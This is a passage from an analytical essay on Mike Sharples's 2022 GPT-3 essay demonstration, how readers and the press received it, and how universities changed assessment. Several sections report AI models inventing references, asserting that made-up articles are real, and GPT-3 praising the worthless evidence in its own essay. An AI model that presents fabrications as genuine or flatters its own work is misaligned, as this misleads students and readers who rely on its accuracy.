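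In the journal article he adds assignments that he thought AI could not generate. Each student would carry out an individual project, report on it, receive feedback and write a critical reflection on that feedback. A reader of the post similarly asked how AI would handle an essay that drew on the student's own experience. Such an assignment might have worked in 2021, since the piece GPT-3 failed in EduRef's test was the one that called for memories and the five senses. But a model that can invent an experiment by Dunn and Dunn can also invent childhood memories, which a teacher cannot check. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* reports that about a fifth of a class used AI for reflective essays despite repeated written warnings. The estimate comes from Turnitin's AI detector, so it shares the faults of detectors, but teaching assistants had independently noticed essays that seemed to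 have two authors.

Another reader asked what kind of writing AI would remain unable to do. Probably no assignment will qualify if the student writes it alone and unobserved. Teachers can still control the conditions, and two more readers suggested ways to do so. One would revive the tutorial in which students read their essays aloud and answer questions. This is hard to fake, but at 20 minutes per student, a class of 150 would take 50 hours. The other had divided assignments into stages, with set readings and regular annotated responses, so that a finished essay could be compared with the student's earlier work. A determined student could generate every stage with AI, but would have to do so consistently for weeks. The same reader admitted that this approach meant much more marking. The extra work would tempt a department to let AI do the marking, which brings back the third premise.

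Alexandra Sinclair of the LSE was not convinced that assessment had to change. In a 2023 post for another LSE blog, she argued for "technological pessimism". She wrote that earlier waves of technology had left the fundamentals of university teaching alone, that language models mimic understanding without having any, and that they might be one more case of hype. She thought universities should bear this in mind before discarding their current assessments. Her prediction now looks wrong, and the point about mimicry does not weaken Sharples's argument, since he agreed with it and a marker sees only the text. But her caution is sound. The four premises don't show that the essay is a poor exercise, and a university could keep setting essays but give them less weight in the degree.

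### Ignore, resist, accommodate

In the journal article, Sharples called the usual response of teachers and institutions to students' devices a "predictable sequence of ignore, resist, then belatedly accommodate". Students took up generative AI without waiting for institutions to accommodate it. Freeman (2025) found in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* that the share of UK undergraduates using it for assessments had risen from 53% to 88% in a year, and the figure in the 2026 edition was 94%.

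Institutions soon could not ignore it. As Sharples expected, they then resisted, using AI detectors that gave disappointing results. But they began to accommodate AI while they were still resisting it. In the 2026 survey, about as many students agreed as disagreed that their institution encouraged them to use AI. The share whose institution supplied AI tools had risen from 9% in 2024 to 38%, and 65% said their assessment had changed a lot because of AI. Students were not asked how it had changed. A few complained of harder exams, which is not the kind of reform Sharples wanted.

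In July 2022, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez forecast that countermeasures would fail and costly exams would follow. Their forecast was more specific and has been more accurate. In November 2026 the Office for Students told English universities to make their assessments "secure", which in many cases will mean testing without AI, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026). EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026) adds that universities whose assessments do not reliably measure knowledge and skills could face sanctions.

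Some institutions now combine the two responses by setting some assessments that exclude AI and others that require it. Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that all institutions do this. Sharples had sketched the same division in August 2022, with AI-assisted exercises for critical reading and argument, and assignments without AI for style, voice and personal reflection.

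## How the post spread and what readers made of it

Sharples's demonstration spread quickly, partly through other people's blogs and newsletters. Most people who discussed the essay in May 2022 mentioned its false reference, but the most prominent account, published in *The Atlantic* a week after ChatGPT's release, left it out.

### How many people saw it

The only audience figure from before ChatGPT is Sharples's own, and it covers the thread, not the post. In his journal article, published on 2 August, he reports that the thread had received 43,000 "engagements". He does not define the term, but Twitter counted almost any interaction with a tweet, including clicking to expand it, liking it, replying or retweeting. One person could account for several engagements, and people who read the thread without clicking on anything were not counted. The figure therefore doesn't show how many people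 read the thread or agreed with him, but it does suggest that the thread had reached well beyond his colleagues by the time the article came out.

The only measure of the post's readership is a ranking without page views. The LSE Impact Blog placed it first among its ten most-read posts published in 2022, in a list that Dementia Researcher's *LSE Impact Blog* (2022) reprinted. The list is dated 2 January 2023, so it covers about a month in which ChatGPT was in the news and people were looking for articles about AI and essays. A month or two could be long enough to affect the ranking. The tenth post discusses the possible death of Twitter, a fear that became common only after Elon Musk bought the company in late October, so it probably collected all its readers in about two months. Sharples's post may have been popular all along, or it may have ranked first because of the readers it gained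 in December.

### Readers in May 2022

In *AI-generated essays* (2022), published two days after Sharples's post, Alastair Creelman, who blogs about online education, called the essay "not particularly insightful but good enough to pass". He mentioned the false citation but expected such weaknesses to disappear because AI "is constantly learning and improving". He was right that later models would do better, but GPT-3 did not learn from being used. Sharples's suggestion that students correct AI-written essays reminded him of an older exercise in which teachers wrote a sample essay full of plagiarism and bad citations for students to repair. He preferred live assessment, such as interviews and debates, and hoped that AI-generated essays would "remain a mere curiosity".

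Stephen Downes picked up the story from Creelman on the same day in OLDaily (2022), his daily newsletter on educational technology. He told subscribers that they had heard the basic message from him before, and called the examples plausible, "right down to the fake references". He went further than Sharples and predicted that assessment would stop and employers would look at a person's professional work instead, regardless of whether AI had helped. This might suit an experienced designer or programmer, but it is less helpful for a school-leaver with no professional work to show, or for a university that has to decide who is ready to become a nurse.

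By 27 May, Rafael Scapin, who coordinates educational technology at Dawson College in Montreal, had published a notice titled *AI-generated essays* (Scapin, 2022). It consists of Sharples's lines about students and teachers both using AI, followed by a link to Creelman's blog, and mentions neither Sharples nor the false reference. The LSE reprinted the full argument in June as *AI now writes essays* (Sharples, 2022).

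### The Spinoff

The journalist Hal Crawford wrote the fullest early account, *AI writing has entered a new dimension*, for The Spinoff on 23 May (Crawford, 2022). He made the false reference central to the article and ran his own experiment. He typed in his draft headline and got 474 words in just over a second, including the claim that GPT-3 was "an entirely new way of doing AI". Crawford pointed out that GPT-3 was in fact a much larger version of GPT-2. He concluded that the program writes by feel, "like a bad marketing department".

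He was less careful with a second test. He gave GPT-3 a dense paragraph by the Stoic philosopher Epictetus and wrote that the clarity of its summary "blew my mind". Epictetus argues there that interpreting a difficult author is nothing to be proud of, and that he himself would blush if his actions did not match the teaching. GPT-3's summary omits this argument and includes advice not to worry about what you don't understand. This kind of error is harder to catch than a false reference, because people ask for a summary when they find the original hard to follow.

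Crawford also interviewed Stephen Marshall, an expert on educational technology at Victoria University of Wellington. Marshall thought contract cheating, whether a human or a machine wrote the work, was a problem because teachers assessed "a product of work" and paid too little attention to how the student had produced it. This is close to the better version of Sharples's fourth premise, that a finished essay no longer proves learning, though Marshall put it more directly than Sharples did. Marshall was optimistic that AI could extend people's thinking, for example by summarising difficult texts, although it had just failed to do this for Crawford.

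Crawford printed his email interview with Sharples in full. Sharples told him that students write essays to learn how to construct an argument and express it clearly and accurately. He said GPT-3 could help with fluency but not with accuracy or logic, and the danger was that students would let it take over and churn out "plausible nonsense". He thought a program could write well-structured arguments with checked facts and relevant references only if it combined neural networks with symbolic systems, which work by explicit rules, and that this would take a "step-change in AI development". His own later essays showed that he was too pessimistic about references, at least on a familiar topic.

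Crawford suggested that transformers would trouble educators because students had also learned by mimicry and teachers had often rewarded form over substance. Sharples agreed. If they are right, the essay's success reveals a weakness in marking as well as what GPT-3 could do.

### Imitators and doubters before ChatGPT

The thread helped to inspire a second demonstration, at the University of Sydney. *Assessment and integrity in the age of essay-writing artificial intelligence* (2022), dated 31 May, looks like an ordinary article for teaching staff, but a note at the end discloses that GPT-3 wrote almost all of it, with prompts and minor edits from Danny Liu. The note credits the idea to Sharples's thread and conversations among colleagues, and recommends the thread for its "actually creative" suggestions about assessment. Because the disclosure comes last, the article is a better test of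 whether readers notice AI writing than Sharples's post, whose title revealed that AI was involved.

The University of Sydney article also contains false statements that the note does not correct. It describes GPT-3 as the product of a collaboration between OpenAI and Google Brain and says that AI has access to the entire internet. Google researchers did invent the transformer, but OpenAI built GPT-3, which could not search the web. The article also refers to a recent presentation to students, and a reader cannot tell whether this took place or GPT-3 made it up. The note praises the program's "insight" (in quotation marks) and mentions only that GPT-3 criticised its own limitations. Sharples, by contrast, checked his essay's reference and told readers that it was false.

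Terry Freedman, a British writer on computing in schools, was more doubtful. In ICT & Computing in Education's *Artificial Intelligence and marking* (2022), he wrote that Sharples had made "a good stab" at showing how teachers might use AI, but that the thread had not entirely convinced him. He also doubted that GPT-3 was open to everyone, and thought that a user needed to be a researcher or have a lot of money or computer memory. He acknowledged that he might be wrong, and OpenAI had in fact dropped its waiting list the previous November. His mistake suggests why the demonstration did not alarm more people, since even someone who wrote about educational technology for a living could assume that students could not get access to such a program.

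In 2018 Freedman had already put a computer-science essay from a generator built as a joke through an automated marker, which gave it 94%. This is stronger evidence for Sharples's worry about AI marking than GPT-3's polite review of its own essay, because Freedman's essay was nonsense and still got a high mark.

Two Canadian anthropologists cited the post as one sign of wider anxiety about AI in the classroom, in a paper apparently written before ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-3 for an academic essay of about 500 words comparing plagiarism to the Borg, the cyborg villains of *Star Trek*, it produced three sentences, repeated word for word. They concluded that most instructors would usually see through such work. Like the readers who could not reproduce Sharples's essay, they may have been unlucky with their prompts. They got more convincing text, with citations, when they had GPT-3 add to passages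 they had already written.

Other people also gave such demonstrations in 2022, and not all of them got the idea from Sharples. Thomas Basbøll, who made his essays that July, credited Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher who had described in *Scientific American* how she had GPT-3 write a paper about itself. In *The Automatic C*, Basbøll also recalled a headline from over a year earlier about AI writing a passing college paper in 20 minutes.

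### *The Atlantic* drops the false reference

Stephen Marche, a novelist and former Shakespeare professor, brought the essay to a much wider public on 6 December 2022 with *The College Essay Is Dead* (Marche, 2022). He opens by asking the reader to imagine being a professor of pedagogy who receives an essay on learning styles, and quotes its first paragraph before revealing that Sharples used GPT-3 to write it. Marche gave the passage a B+ because it "reads like filler, but so do most student essays".

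Marche linked to the whole essay and described it as "complete with references". He did not mention that it had only one reference, which was false. Sharples calls the reference "plausible-looking but fake", so readers who followed the link would have learned this, but most magazine readers probably do not follow links.

The extract that Marche graded B+ also makes GPT-3 look better than the full essay does. It is the first paragraph, which has 88 words, about a fifth of the essay, and Sharples wrote the first eight. The paragraph cites nobody and makes no claim about any study, so GPT-3 had little to get wrong. The invented research begins in the third paragraph.

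Sharples had shown that GPT-3 could write fluently but that its evidence was worthless, which gave teachers a reason to worry about cheating and students a reason not to trust the program. Because of the omission, Marche's readers learned only about the fluency. He was writing about what would happen to the humanities if AI could write passable essays, and for that purpose a false reference matters only if the marker looks it up. But a student who read his article might have concluded that the references were also ready to hand in.

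Other organisations then repeated Marche's version. Hackley School in New York State quoted the opening of The Atlantic's *The College Essay Is Dead* on its web page about AI, including the B+ and the phrase about references. The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, reproduced the opening under the article's other title, *Will ChatGPT Kill the Student Essay* (Marche, 2022).

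Marche expected academia to take ten years to respond to the technology. Students would need two years to work it out, professors three more to notice, and administrators another five to decide "what, if anything, to do about it". On that timetable, professors would still be noticing until the end of 2027, and administrators would have until the end of 2032. Change has come much faster than that. By 2026, most UK undergraduates were using AI for assessed work and said that their assessment had changed a lot because of it. Marche based his estimate on his experience of universities and may have been right about how slowly they usually move, but he did not allow for how quickly students' use of AI would force them to respond.

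### Academic readers after ChatGPT

The false reference also received little attention on the blog where Sharples had reported it. On 12 January 2023, the LSE Impact Blog published *Hype, or the future of learning and teaching* by Clare Williams of Kent Law School, which discusses three weaknesses of AI-written essays. Williams (2023) does not respond to Sharples or name him, and links to his post only once, as background, in a sentence about AI's challenge to established teaching. One of the weaknesses she discusses is that ChatGPT invents sources, but her main evidence for this is a Reddit post by an American instructor.

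The other two weaknesses Williams identified were that ChatGPT had no information about events after 2021 and that it could compare authors' views but not engage deeply with their arguments. She illustrated the article with one ChatGPT essay, on regulatory governance. A reader noted in the comments that the essay never defined the term, which is perhaps a better example of shallow analysis than any in the article. Williams warned that all three weaknesses might be gone within a year. She was right to be cautious about current affairs and references, since ChatGPT could soon search the web.

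She proposed that students have ChatGPT produce an outline, then criticise, correct and extend it. Another commenter objected that people cannot edit well unless they can write, so students should work mainly on their own sentences. Sharples's similar exercise is less open to this objection because it ends with students writing their own version of the essay.

Imogen Casebourne, who leads research at the DEFI Cambridge Innovation Lab, came across the problem of false references independently. Soon after ChatGPT's release, she asked it for an introduction to the future of AI in education, with references. Some of the authors were real, but she could not find most of the articles. ChatGPT described them as "real articles that have been published in academic journals" and summarised their findings on request. She tried other topics, searched several academic databases and got much the same result.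 She later found that Sharples had noticed the same problem with GPT-3, and remarked that it seemed to have received little attention in recent debates.

Casebourne then gave ChatGPT one of its own lists and asked it to write about the possibility that it was producing fake references. This time it identified two well-known papers as real and questioned two others, although she had not told it which ones she doubted. When Sharples asked GPT-3 to assess his essay, it had praised the evidence. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Casebourne's mentioned possible fakes, which made an expression of doubt likely, and the two papers ChatGPT accepted are among the most cited in AI research. If the prompts do explain the difference, a student who only asked ChatGPT to check an essay might still have received praise.
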